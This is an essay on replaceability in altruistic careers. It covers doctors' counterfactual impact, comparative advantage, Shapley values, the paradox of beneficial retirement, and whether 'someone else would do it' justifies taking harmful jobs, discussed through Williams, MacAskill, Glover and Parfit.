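In 2026, Todd estimated that a doctor saves about one life for every ten years of work, or four in a career, and said the figure was uncertain to within an order of magnitude. That much uncertainty seems about right, since Lewis fitted a curve to countries' ill health twice and got 645 healthy years the first time and 200 the second. The gap between the average doctor and one more doctor is better established, since both versions put the extra doctor's impact at less than a third of the average. There is also a good explanation for the gap. Lewis wrote that when he left clinical practice, there wasn't a "Greg-shaped hole" in the health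 service. His colleagues took over the most important things he would have done and dropped the least important things on their own lists.

A doctor can do much more good where there are few others. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*, Lewis used his model to estimate that an extra doctor prevents the loss of 2.5 healthy years annually in Britain, 14 in India and 141 in Burundi. India has 70 doctors per 100,000 people, and Burundi has 10. Over 40 years, the doctor in Burundi would save about 188 lives. Lewis was cautious about these figures, because very poor countries may need sanitation, food and community health workers more than highly trained doctors. He also noticed that Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends doctors to such places, is selective about whom it accepts but always keen for donations, which suggests it is shorter of money than of willing doctors.

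His figures also allow a rough check of Sophie's case. If she gives $100,000 a year for 40 years and saves a life for every $5,000, Lewis's figure, she saves 800 people. If she goes to Burundi and half of her work would have happened without her, she saves 94, so giving saves about nine times as many. If she goes to India, she saves about nine, and giving saves about 85 times as many. MacAskill's figure of 40 times lies between the two, but Sophie would need to know where the charity planned to send her before relying on it.

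### Where to look for gaps

Lewis found that medicine in a rich country leaves few important gaps, and Rieber suspected the same of most fields already full of competent people. In a 2015 essay, Rieber weighed a career in funding research. She could direct tens of millions of dollars to useful science, but so could the funders already doing that job. She would spend more on preventing pandemics, but the American government was already spending a billion dollars a year on biosecurity. She concluded that much career advice for altruists amounts to doing an ordinary job extremely well.

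Rieber, then a doctoral student in bioinformatics, gave several reasons why research works better than its critics believe. The United States has 1.47 million researchers, so someone is probably working on nearly any good idea. She had been developing an obscure method for filtering noise out of genetic data when another group published a much better one. Researchers also enjoy harshly criticizing each other's work, and her weekly lab meetings brought adults close to tears. Because researchers spend a long time thinking about each problem, they avoid many hasty mistakes.

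Rieber advised altruists to look for places where the incentives are bad, which she thought a better guide than looking for people who think badly. She borrowed a diagram from libertarian economists that sorts spending by whose money it is and who benefits. People tend to be careful when they spend their own money on themselves, and careless when they spend other people's money on other people. Governments do a lot of this careless spending. They also face little competition, and their voters want both lower taxes and higher spending. Private donors get little feedback on whether their gifts work. Rieber recommended more advocacy and less research, with the aim of improving incentives rather than winning particular policies, though she accepted that advocacy is somewhat crowded too.

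Her evidence comes mainly from one field, and it has a bias she doesn't mention, because a researcher notices when somebody beats her to an idea but never sees a rival paper on an idea that nobody pursues. A commenter on her essay thought that science has plenty of bad incentives of its own, since researchers get credit for publishing and funders prefer safe projects that promise a little progress. Bad incentives tend to keep a gap open even after somebody has found it. For example, if voters punish a mayor for spending on flood defences that may not be needed for 50 years, they will also punish an altruist who replaces him if he does the same.

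Another commenter suggested that altruists are hard to replace mainly because of their unusual motivation, not unusual skill. They will study an important question that attracts no grants, give to a charity that provides no warm feelings, or support a good policy that their own political side dislikes. Someone else added policies so technical that they bore everyone. This explanation fits Sophie's case rather well, since many people could do her lucrative job as well as she could, but very few of them would give away two-thirds of their pay.

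Motivation makes less difference where everyone shares it. If the forty applicants for Tom's charity job all care about the cause as much as he does, his motivation doesn't set him apart. It could in a government department where his ambitious colleagues all want to work on the minister's favourite project and nobody else wants the dull job of checking whether the water is safe.

### Why is nobody doing it?

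Work may go undone because it is useless or impossible, so a lack of other people working on it is often a bad sign. It is a worse sign if competent people with sensible incentives have already chosen projects in the field. Suppose a field contains 100 possible projects, of which 10 are good. If such people have taken up 8 of the good projects and none of the bad, only 2 of the remaining 92 are good, or one in 46. If bad incentives have instead led people to take up only 2 of the good projects and none of the bad, 8 of the remaining 98 are good, or about one in 12.

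That is a further reason to follow Rieber's advice and ask why people have left something alone. Some innocent explanations would be encouraging, such as that the project brings no prestige or helps people who can't pay. A commenter on her essay suggested another, that large donors are reluctant to fund 20 projects of which 19 will fail, even when the one success would make up for the cost of all 20. Learning that three capable teams had each tried the project for a year and given up would be much less encouraging.

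Someone who fills a real gap may only be doing what another person would have done later. Lewis pointed out that if Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin had never worked on polio, somebody else would have developed a vaccine. Their counterfactual impact is therefore roughly the number of people the vaccine protects each year multiplied by the number of years by which they brought it forward. Polio used to paralyse hundreds of thousands of people a year, so even a week's difference would have spared thousands of children. Todd made the same point about David Nalin, who helped to show that drinking water with the right proportions of sugar and salt treats dehydration almost as well as an intravenous drip. Someone else would have worked this out eventually, but the treatment has since prevented so many deaths that even a small speed-up matters a great deal. Developing a slightly better way to filter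 genetic data a few months early would matter much less.

The advice also becomes less useful as more people take it. MacAskill acknowledged that if his argument convinced everyone, the world would still need charity workers, farmers and train drivers. The argument works only because so few rich people give much away, which he hoped would change. Lewis likewise noted that if every would-be doctor in Britain read his posts and did something else, becoming a doctor would eventually do a lot more good. Something similar may already have happened to donations. Lewis first estimated that a donor could buy a year of healthy life for about $25. In the update, the figure was about $167, based on a cost of $5,000 to save a life. He attributed the increase partly to better research and partly to donors having already funded the cheapest opportunities.

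If too many of the town's reading volunteers switch to the neglected group, the gain disappears. With 1,000 volunteers helping children, 10 helping adults and k at 100 for both, the logarithmic curve gives a total of about 921 units of good. If 500 of the children's volunteers switch to adults, the total rises to about 1,245, which is almost exactly the most the town can achieve. But if 990 switch, the numbers are reversed and the total is again about 921. Each of the 990 may have made a sensible decision based on last month's figures. To do better, they would have to find out what the others were planning and which of them were good at teaching adults.

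## The case for comparative advantage among people who share an aim

Each of the 990 volunteers who switched to teaching adults could reasonably have asked how much good they would do there if everyone else stayed put, but the others were asking the same thing. In 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016), Todd called this way of deciding the "single-player" approach. He thought it had worked pretty well when effective altruism was small, but that it breaks down among thousands of people who change their plans in response to one another.

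He objected to the single-player approach, not to counterfactual impact itself. A correct estimate of what would happen without you has to include how other people would react, and the single-player approach leaves that out. In *Doing good together*, a longer article that replaced the first, Todd (2018) accepted that treating other people's actions as fixed is often a reasonable shortcut. If the other donors to a cause give out of emotional attachment and will give the same whatever you do, you can work out where their money will go and fund the best remaining option.

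The shortcut fails when the other donors think as you do. Suppose a charity needs $100 and two donors both believe it deserves the money. Both wait, because each would rather the other paid so that she can fund something nobody else would. The charity's managers spend months fundraising and learn to ask for more than they need. Todd suggested that such donors split the cost in proportion to their total giving that year. If one gives $200 a year and the other gives $100, they would pay about $67 and $33.

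Todd saw the same problem in hiring. When 80,000 Hours was looking for a researcher, several candidates held back because they thought they would be replaceable. Rob Wiblin took the job, and Todd thought Wiblin was probably better than any of them, so on the single-player view they had chosen well. But Wiblin had to give up running the Centre for Effective Altruism, another organisation in the movement. A colleague then spent half his time filling that gap, and the colleague's own project needed a new director. None of this would have been necessary if one of the hesitant candidates had taken the job. However, this is one employer's account of his own recruitment, and he doesn't mention what those candidates did instead, which may have been just as useful.

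### Two people and two posts

Suppose a small malaria charity needs one researcher and one manager, and Aisha and Bruno are the only candidates. The table gives the units of good that each would do in a year.

| | Research | Management |
|---|---|---|
| **Aisha** | 10 | 8 |
| **Bruno** | 6 | 1 |

Aisha is better than Bruno at both jobs, and she is better at research than at management. But if she does the research, Bruno has to manage, and they produce 11 units in total (10 + 1). If she manages and he does the research, they produce 14 (8 + 6). Aisha gives up 2 units by managing, whereas Bruno would give up 5.

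Bruno would be wrong to take a job only if he could do it better than the next person. He is 4 units worse than Aisha at research and 7 units worse at management, so he would take neither, and the charity would lose the 6 units he could have added. He should take the research job, where he falls short of her by less, and Aisha should take the management job, where she leads by more. With two people and two posts, comparing the gaps in this way always gives the higher total. Todd (2017) used a similar example in a conference talk, *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, to argue against the oversimplified view of replaceability for which he had apologised in 2015.

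Aisha only needs to know how much better Bruno is at research than at management, not exactly how good he is at either job. She should manage if the difference is more than the 2 units she would give up by doing so, and do the research if it is less.

She also needs to know how many people the charity can use in each role. If it could use two researchers at full value, both should do research, for a total of 16, and comparative advantage wouldn't matter. 80,000 Hours points out that comparative advantage becomes important when a role has diminishing returns, or when the roles depend on each other, as marketing depends on having an event to advertise.

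Finally, Aisha has to know what Bruno will do. Suppose there is a probability p that he will take whichever post she leaves, and that otherwise he will do something useless. Then Aisha can expect a total of 8 + 6p if she manages and 10 + p if she does research, so she should manage only if p is above 0.4.

Comparative advantage can also determine who should donate and who should do direct work. 80,000 Hours imagined a group of 60 people in which each direct worker costs $2. Thirty of them could each do 3 units of good in direct work or donate $4. The other thirty could each do 1 unit or donate $2. If the thirty low earners donate, their $60 pays for all the high earners to do direct work, which produces 90 units. If twenty of the high earners donate instead, their $80 pays for everyone else to do direct work, but the group produces only 60 units. The low earners should therefore donate, because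 the high earners can donate twice as much as they can but do three times as much good in direct work.

Something like this happened at the start of 80,000 Hours. Todd and a colleague, Matt, were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Matt could earn more and that Todd would be the better manager. Todd took the job, and Matt became one of its largest early donors. They were unusually well placed to compare themselves because they knew each other and were choosing between the same two roles.

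### What the other candidate does instead

MacAskill's Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor, and the next candidate would save nine, so her impact looked like one life a week. That leaves out what the other doctor does once Sophie has the job. Todd argued that people who share an aim should count this too:

impact = your output − your substitute's output in that post + what your substitute does elsewhere.

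If the other doctor goes to a second charity and saves six extra lives a week there, Sophie's impact is 10 − 9 + 6 = 7. Giving was 200 times better than working for the charity by MacAskill's method when the substitute was this good. Counting the six lives saved at the second charity reduces that to about 29 times. Sophie can mostly ignore such effects when she considers the lucrative job, because the person she displaces there would probably do little good anywhere.

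The last two terms tend to offset each other. If the other doctor would certainly have taken the post, Sophie loses credit for the nine lives he would have saved there but gains credit for whatever he does next. If he would never have taken it, both terms are zero. Sophie's impact will usually still be less than her output, since his second choice is probably less useful than the job he lost. He may also displace somebody at the second charity, so the figure of six lives should include only what he adds there.

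People can easily misuse the formula by changing the comparison halfway through. Without Aisha, Bruno would presumably do the research, where he is most useful. If she takes the research post, her impact is 10 − 6 + 1 = 5. If she manages, she displaces nobody, and her impact is 8. The difference of 3 matches the gap between the two totals, 14 and 11. But if Aisha assumed that Bruno would have managed without her, she would calculate her impact as a manager as 8 − 1 + 6 = 13, and take credit for research he would have done anyway.

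The formula also assumes that the freed person's work is worth as much to you as it is to him. Suppose the other doctor moves to an animal charity, and Sophie thinks his achievements there are worth a tenth of the six lives he could have saved in medicine. Her impact is then 10 − 9 + 0.6 = 1.6, which is close to the simple answer. If he displaces somebody in turn, the problem may get worse, because each person further along the chain is likely to have less in common with Sophie. If only a tenth of the community shares her priorities, work far along the chain may be worth little more to her than a tenth of its value to the people doing it.

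This argument is a reason to prefer donating, or taking posts that would otherwise stay empty, because most of the good then comes from your own choice. It counts most against competitive jobs at organisations that serve many causes, where the other applicants may want different things. Taken literally, it even implies that you should apply to the organisation whose cause you value least, so that its best applicant has to go somewhere better. Doing that would require misleading the employer, and members of a community where people did it would soon stop trusting each other.

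Todd thought people should give some weight to the priorities of others in their community. In his example, you think one option is worth 10 and another 11, while everyone else thinks the first is worth 30 and the second 10. He would usually take the first, because the others might know better and because they will be more willing to help you later. That seems sensible when the disagreement is small. But if Sophie has thought hard about the animal charity and still believes it does almost no good, she should count the other doctor's work there as worth almost nothing.

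### Shapley values

People's counterfactual impacts often don't add up to what they achieved together. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Amy, who performs CPR on a drowning victim while Bob calls an ambulance. If the victim would have died had either of them been absent, each has a counterfactual impact of one life, although together they saved only one. Both counts are correct, but they can cause a practical problem when money is involved. Todd imagined that GiveWell, which researches charities, and The Life You Can Save, which promotes them, together raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. If each spends $6, each can truthfully claim to have turned $6 into $10, but their donors have spent $12 to raise that $10.

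Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommended a method from game theory for dividing the credit. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the total by joining, taken over every order in which the group could have formed. Suppose two people work on a project worth 10. If either could have done it alone, whoever joins first adds 10 and the second adds nothing. If the project needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each person comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5 in both cases.

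| | Either person is enough | The project needs both |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual impact of each person** | 0 | 10 |
| **Sum of counterfactual impacts** | 0 | 20 |
| **Shapley value of each person** | 5 | 5 |
| **Sum of Shapley values** | 10 | 10 |

Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Either man would have given us calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but it would be odd to conclude that neither deserves credit. Shapley values avoid this problem because they always add up to the total impact. They also give equal shares to people who make equal contributions, and nothing to anyone who never adds anything. If a project has two stages, each person's share of the whole is the sum of her shares of the stages. No other way of dividing the credit has all these properties.

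Sempere also applied the method to a job worth 100 units, whose applicants are all equally good and would otherwise be idle. With two applicants, the organisation gets 66.7 units of credit and each applicant gets 16.7. With three, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant 8.3. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8 (Sempere gave 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six). Most of the credit therefore goes to the organisation that created the post, which seems fair when plenty of people could fill it.

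Sempere went further and argued that people will do the most good overall if each chooses what maximises their own Shapley value per dollar. He imagined twenty people who could either work together on a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, so he thought people who maximised counterfactual impact would join the project and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 alone, so people who maximised Shapley value would work alone and produce 200 in total.

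This example depends on what the twenty people expect. Joining the project adds 100 only if the other nineteen join too. If the others are all working alone, the twentieth person adds nothing by joining and 10 by working alone, so she should also work alone by counterfactual reasoning. If the other nineteen have irrevocably committed to the project, she should join. The group could avoid the worse outcome by talking beforehand, without dividing credit.

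The post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for counterfactual value where people cooperate. Other contributors to the EA Forum have disputed this, and I think they are right when the question is what to do next. In the table above, each person's Shapley value is 5 whether the project needs one person or two, but the best decision differs between the two cases. Suppose either person is enough, and each could instead do something else worth 4. One of them should leave, which would raise the total from 10 to 14, but someone who compares a share of 5 with an alternative of 4 will stay. Suppose instead that the project needs both, one person has already done his half, and the other could do something else worth 6. She should finish the project, because that adds 10, but if she compares her share of 5 with 6, she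 will leave and his work will be wasted.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that this misuses them. If one person has already done his half, only the other still has a choice to make, so the calculation should include only her. Her Shapley value is then 10, the same as her counterfactual impact. Defenders can also fix the example where either person is enough by letting each possible group make the best use of its members. Either person alone can produce 10 and the two together can produce 14, so each gets 7. But to calculate this, you must already know that the best plan is for one of them to leave, so you don't need the Shapley value to find that out.

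Another defence is that few decisions are final, since the same funders deal with each other year after year. If a large foundation always lets others pay first, they may pay less next time. The foundation has good reason to consider this, but a careful estimate of its counterfactual impact would include those later reactions.

A person's share of the credit can also change when her work has not. Sempere imagined an Indian state that vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, but this falls to about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Either way, the reminders get 500,000 more people vaccinated, and a donor needs to know that figure before paying for them.

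Shapley values are more useful for sharing out a prize once the work is finished than for deciding what to fund. If GiveWell has already done its research, spending $6 on promotion brings in $10, so a donor should fund it. A donor who gave promotion only half the credit would value it at $5, refuse, and miss a $4 gain. If neither organisation has spent anything yet, donors should compare the full $12 cost of research and promotion with the $10 it would raise, and fund neither. They can get both answers by counting only the costs and benefits that still depend on their decision.

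### Comparative advantage or neglectedness?

Almost none of the town's reading volunteers would be a hundred times better at teaching children than adults, so the first to move should be whoever is willing. Once the two groups are about the same size, only which group each person is better at teaching matters. So neglectedness mostly determines how many people should move, and comparative advantage determines which ones.

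Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* similarly argues that, because the world doesn't divide its efforts efficiently among problems, a severely neglected problem may be worth working on even for someone who has less of an advantage there. If efforts were already divided efficiently, everyone should follow their comparative advantage.

Todd recommended that members of a community list the opportunities worth taking, work out how many people each should ideally have, and move towards the ones most short of people. Neglectedness then depends partly on what the group still lacks. He guessed that about 40% of the effort should go to the most effective area and the rest to various others, but warned that such figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. In his 2017 talk, he gave Gregory Lewis as an example of someone who had chosen by comparative advantage. Lewis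 thought the risks from AI might be a higher priority in general, but he was a doctor, and the community was short of people who knew about public health and pandemics.

The importance of comparative advantage also depends on whether anyone else will do the neglected work. You should usually leave it to a better-suited colleague who is ready to do it, but if there isn't one, doing it moderately well is much better than leaving it undone. Coordination is easier in a small team, where people can discuss who will do what. 80,000 Hours suspected that comparative advantage matters less in large populations, where adding one person barely changes the value of adding another.

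The greatest difficulty is finding out what your comparative advantage is. To judge whether it is research, you need to compare your research ability with that of other researchers and also know how good they would be at everything else they might do. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post written from the employer's side at the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that job applicants often get this wrong. Some say they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database and should therefore stay there. They have considered who can do the work but not how much anyone needs it. A charity may need a mediocre graphic designer much more than a company needs the world's best database optimiser.

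The post concludes that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them, because two friends are rarely the only candidates for the same two jobs. It advises people to apply and let the employer compare the candidates. A software engineer who commented on the post had already learned from this kind of comparison. He considered himself better at engineering than at writing, but he had not had much luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism and kept winning small prizes in its writing contests.

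Another common mistake, according to *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, is to use inconsistent comparison groups. For instance, a programmer might compare her programming with the general public's and her management with professional managers', and conclude that she should write software. But if half the people in her community can program and hardly any can run an office, she may well be more useful running the office.

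80,000 Hours suggests asking employers how much you would add, how much the next-best candidate would add, and what that candidate would do otherwise. You can also ask how large an annual donation they would accept in place of your work. Employers know a lot about their applicants but may only be guessing where the people they reject will go. They may also exaggerate how much they need someone they want to hire, and Todd acknowledged that their answers to the donation question might be too high.

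Tom has less to find out than most applicants, because the charity has already compared him with the other forty and offered him the job. He could still ask how close the runner-up was and where that person would probably go instead. If Tom was well ahead, or if the runner-up would do something else that Tom values, he has much less reason to turn the offer down than he thought.

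## Whether "someone else would do it" justifies stepping aside or doing harm

Suppose Tom takes the charity job after all, and a year later somebody turns up who would do it better. The reasoning that made him hesitate before he accepted now seems to tell him to resign. The philosopher Saul Smilansky (2005), in *The Paradox of Beneficial Retirement*, argued that many hard-working people are in this position. A short version of the argument from his book *Ten Moral Paradoxes*, which appears in Futility Closet's *Stepping Down* (2010), runs roughly as follows:

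1. In certain professions, many people are waiting to get in.
2. Half of the people already working in these professions are below average.
3. Leaving would not cause any of them enormous hardship.
4. Therefore, each of them should consider giving up their place to a newcomer.

Smilansky concluded that many workers could do nothing better, professionally, than resign. The paradox concerns competent people whose work does good, since nobody is puzzled that a plainly dangerous surgeon should stop. He proposed an "Existential Test", in which a worker asks how things would go without her. A surgeon who saves 96 patients where her substitute would have saved 98 fails this test, and the more she cares about her patients, the more reason she has to stop operating.

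However, a below-average worker does not always have a reason to step aside. Suppose the five surgeons in a town score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and any newcomer would score 95. The two weakest should consider leaving. Once two newcomers have replaced them, the average rises from 100 to 104 and three of the five surgeons are below it, but none of those three has a reason to leave, because the next newcomer would be no better. A worker should therefore compare herself with whoever would actually replace her, and the people waiting for a job may include many whom employers have already turned down.

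*Must I Retire Now?* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a similar stopping point, at which every worker with a job is better than the average worker without one. It calls the assumption of a fixed number of jobs "very strong" and adds that nobody needs to retire if wages reflect what workers produce and better doctors take the harder cases. The surgeon who scores 80 might be perfectly good at repairing hernias, in which case the town could keep her and also hire a newcomer.

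Philosophy, et cetera's *Beneficent Retirement and Academic Successorships* (2020) extends the argument to academics who are better than average. After a long career, most of them have probably already made their most valuable contributions, and their discipline would gain more from new voices. Over a century, a university could fill one permanent position with two people for 50 years each or three for 33. Having three careers would be better for the people who want these jobs and would cost less, since senior professors earn much more.

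Some invented figures suggest that the extra turnover would do little damage. If an established professor does 100 units of good work a year and a newcomer does 60 in each of her first two years, making three appointments in a century instead of two loses 80 units. If professors do 10% less after their 33rd year in the post, two 50-year careers lose 10 × 17 × 2 = 340 units.

All this depends on the university hiring a successor, as Philosophy, et cetera acknowledges. If the university abolishes the position, the professor's students lose her and get no replacement. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2024), a blog about academic philosophy, suspected that professors who stay beyond 67 or so each prevent more than one new appointment, because universities hadn't budgeted for such late retirements. But he admitted knowing very little about university budgets.

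### Is there a duty to be replaced?

Smilansky claimed only that many people have a substantial moral and personal reason to retire, and he allowed that expecting them to do so might be too demanding. The philosopher James Lenman replied in *Why I Have No Plans to Retire* (2007), defending what its subtitle calls "moderate professional complacency". On this view, a person who does her job well may carry on without worrying that a stranger might do it better. Smilansky responded the same year and stood by the paradox, which he described as one about integrity. He still thought that many people, perhaps most in many professions, ought to seriously consider retiring. Someone could agree with both philosophers by seriously considering retirement and then deciding to stay.

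Lang (2014), in *Jobs, Institutions, and Beneficial Retirement*, objected that a job doesn't only advance the goals of a profession. It is also part of a career, in which a person can hope for security and fulfilment. A family of six would get more out of a four-bedroom house than a widower who lives there alone, but few people think he must move out. If a surgeon's job is partly hers, as the house is his, she too may keep it even when somebody else could put it to better use. Smilansky could reply that the widower's house exists for his benefit, whereas hospitals employ surgeons to benefit patients.

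But secure jobs also benefit patients. If surgeons had to leave whenever someone better came along, fewer people would spend ten years learning surgery. A hospital can therefore have good reason to let its staff stay even when a particular replacement would be better. Lang compares the paradox with an argument by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that talented people who truly believed in equality wouldn't demand extra pay for working productively. In both cases, an institution lets people do something that benefits themselves, and a philosopher asks whether a conscientious person would do it. Lang thinks both philosophers overlook how closely personal reasons are connected with institutional ones.

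So being replaceable gives a person a reason to leave if her replacement would be better, but it doesn't by itself create a duty. The reason is stronger the better the replacement would be. If a surgeon learns that two more of every hundred patients die under her care than would under her replacement's, she should at least hand over the operations in which that gap arises. A lecturer can stay without doing wrong if his successor would only be slightly more entertaining.

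### George and the weapons laboratory

The surgeon's substitute would do more good than she does, but in arguments for taking harmful jobs, the substitute would do more harm. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973). George is a chemist who can't find work and has a young family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such objections and will pursue the research more zealously.

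If only the outcome matters, George should obviously accept the job, since his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought that any theory that makes this obvious must leave something out. George has built his life around certain convictions, but under that theory he must set them aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. He is also as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself.

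Williams paired George's case with that of Jim, a traveller who comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one captive, the soldiers will free the other nineteen. As MacAskill points out, Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. Williams objected to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, because it makes even Jim's decision look easy.

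Critics sometimes call people like George self-indulgent, because they seem to care more about their own virtue than about the victims. A utilitarian can admire George's disgust as a sign of good character and still think he should overcome it. But George may be thinking about what the gas does to people, rather than about his own virtue, and find that he can't help make it.

### The engineer at the oil company

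MacAskill accepted that George has a strong reason to refuse, but he thought that many people considering controversial jobs are in a different position. Having argued that Sophie should earn money and give it away, he asked whether she might do so as an engineer for a petrochemical company. He reasoned as follows:

1. Carbon dioxide harms everyone in the world slightly, so people are worse off only if total emissions rise.
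2. If Sophie refuses the job, another engineer will take it.
3. Sophie will cause no more emissions than that engineer would, and perhaps less, since she cares about the harm.
4. Therefore, nobody is worse off if she takes the job.
5. The people she helps with her donations are better off.

If the world's poorest people understood all this, MacAskill argued, every one of them would ask Sophie to take the job.

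Taking other jobs changes who gets hurt. If Sophie speculates on wheat, she will make different trades from the person she replaces, so some people who would otherwise have eaten may go hungry. MacAskill thought such a job could still be the better choice as long as she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. How much good her donations must do then depends on how she compares with her replacement.

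| Effect of Sophie taking the job | MacAskill's comparison | When the job is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| No victim is worse off | Jim shoots one captive, who would have died anyway, and saves nineteen | When her donations, or her influence on the job, help others more |
| Different victims, but less harm than her replacement would do | Somebody diverts a runaway train from five people towards one | Even if she earns no more than in a harmless job |
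| Different victims, and as much harm or more | A pilot bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die | Only if her donations do much more good than the harm |

The third step of the petrochemical argument is the weakest. When MacAskill discussed Sophie's charity job, he assumed that a charity with good selection methods would pick the best applicant. An oil company presumably selects its engineers with some care too. If it prefers Sophie to the runner-up, she will probably help it produce more oil, and more emissions, than the runner-up would have.

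Suppose the runner-up's work would lead to 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and Sophie is 10% more effective. She is then responsible for an extra 1,000 tonnes. She could pay to prevent the same amount elsewhere, but at $50 a tonne, that would use up half of the $100,000 she planned to give away. She could also do her job slightly badly on purpose, but then she might soon lose her salary.

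MacAskill used the industrialist Oskar Schindler to show that working for an immoral organisation isn't always immoral. Schindler supplied the German army during the Second World War and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He also ran his factories badly on purpose, so he is a good example of somebody who takes a harmful position to make it less harmful. His example gives less support to the choice of an engineer who produces as much oil as anyone else would and gives away her salary.

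MacAskill also argued that most applicants, unlike George, would not sacrifice their integrity. Many young people have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and others have one that rests on a mistake. If a climate campaigner objects to oil companies only because they warm the planet, and she could reduce warming by working for one, integrity requires her to drop the objection. His example was Friedrich Engels, who hated the capitalist firm he worked for but stayed for years so that he could support Karl Marx.

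This argument may also undermine George's reason for refusing. If George objects to the laboratory only because he wants fewer chemical weapons, he is making the campaigner's mistake, since he could slow the research by joining. Integrity gives him a reason to refuse only if he is committed to not making such weapons himself, whoever else makes them. But a campaigner could have the same kind of commitment about oil. Engels may not have had such a commitment, because he wanted to abolish a whole economic system and could do that without first leaving his job.

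### Shooting before the hitman does

Suppose a hitman is going to shoot a man at noon. His client offers you $10,000 to do it at 11:59 instead, and you would give the money to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000. The victim loses one minute of life and two other people live. Nearly everyone would still call it murder. The victim has a right not to be killed by you, and he doesn't lose it just because someone else is about to kill him.

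Jim's case complicates this reply because he also kills a man who would have died anyway, so anyone who agrees with Williams about Jim can't say that such killings are always wrong. One difference is that Jim saves nineteen people from the same soldiers. Another is that the captives in Williams's story beg Jim to accept, while the hitman's target makes no such request. This suggests that it matters whether the victims would want you to take part, which is close to the question MacAskill asked about the oil company.

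MacAskill refused to defend careers such as contract killing. He thought that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, that it would discredit earning to give, and that the moral reasons against it are much stronger than those against working in oil. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, objects that replaceability alone sets no limit on what a person may do. The objection is right about the condition that nobody ends up worse off, because a hitman whose victims would all have died anyway meets that condition.

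In a comment on that post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that the limit should be gross violations of rights. The hitman's work is wrong in itself, whereas a trader's may be harmful only through its indirect effects, so in the trader's case it seems reasonable to consider what would have happened otherwise. The blogger thought this might work in most cases, but she imagined ten hitmen who each give the same victim a tenth of a fatal dose. All ten have done something terrible, though none gave enough to kill him. She also wondered whether speculation in food might violate people's right to eat, though another commenter cited Adam Smith's argument that such speculation doesn't cause hunger.

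The same post also raises a worry about self-deception. A banker can easily count the lives her donations save, but she can hardly estimate the harm she helps cause. She also takes all the credit for her gifts while sharing the blame for the harm with thousands of colleagues. The drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and health centres and may well have thought of himself as a benefactor. Mexican drug cartels give people meals, toys and money. One commenter replied that the cartels do this to win public support. That is very likely true, but a drug lord can want public support and still believe he is generous.

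Another commenter doubted that a hitman who gave his fees to a malaria charity would still be giving after ten years among criminals. Others expected good people to improve a bad industry from the inside. Both surely happen, and neither side offered data on which is more common. These worries about character concern consequences, so a careful altruist could include them in her estimate. The hitman's victim has a different kind of complaint, which would remain even if the estimate were perfect.

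### Harm that many people do together

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits steal lunch from a hundred villagers, each bandit taking one villager's hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. The villagers are just as hungry as before, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concluded that each bandit has still done as much harm as if he had stolen a whole lunch.

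Glover's example refutes the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. It is a weaker reply to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If another bandit will take each bean you leave, leaving it feeds nobody. MacAskill can therefore accept Glover's example, and he does treat every tonne of carbon dioxide as a small harm to everyone. He says only that Sophie doesn't add to the total.

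In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed a case closer to the second excuse. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If neither has harmed him, it seems that nobody has done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answered that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. The relevant acts are those of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

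Parfit's principle condemns both gunmen, but it is harder to apply to George, because his rival is willing to make weapons but hasn't made any yet. If George takes the job, he and his colleagues will be the ones making the weapons, and they could stop the laboratory's work by walking out together. So the principle gives George a reason not to join them. It doesn't settle whether he should refuse, because by joining he would also slow the work, and Parfit said only that belonging to such a group *may* make an act wrong.

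The excuse also becomes true partly because people believe it. Suppose forty chemists could do the job, all of them hate chemical weapons, and each accepts that somebody else would do it anyway. The laboratory can then hire any of them, although it would have no staff if they all refused. Suppose instead that George refuses and that each of the other 39 would accept with a probability of one in ten, independently of the rest. The chance that the job stays empty is

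0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.016,

or less than 2%. But if each would accept with a probability of only one in fifty, the chance is 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. One refusal therefore does more good where refusing is already common, and people who refuse publicly may help to make it common. Glover thought that people who say "it makes no difference" often overlook this kind of influence on others.

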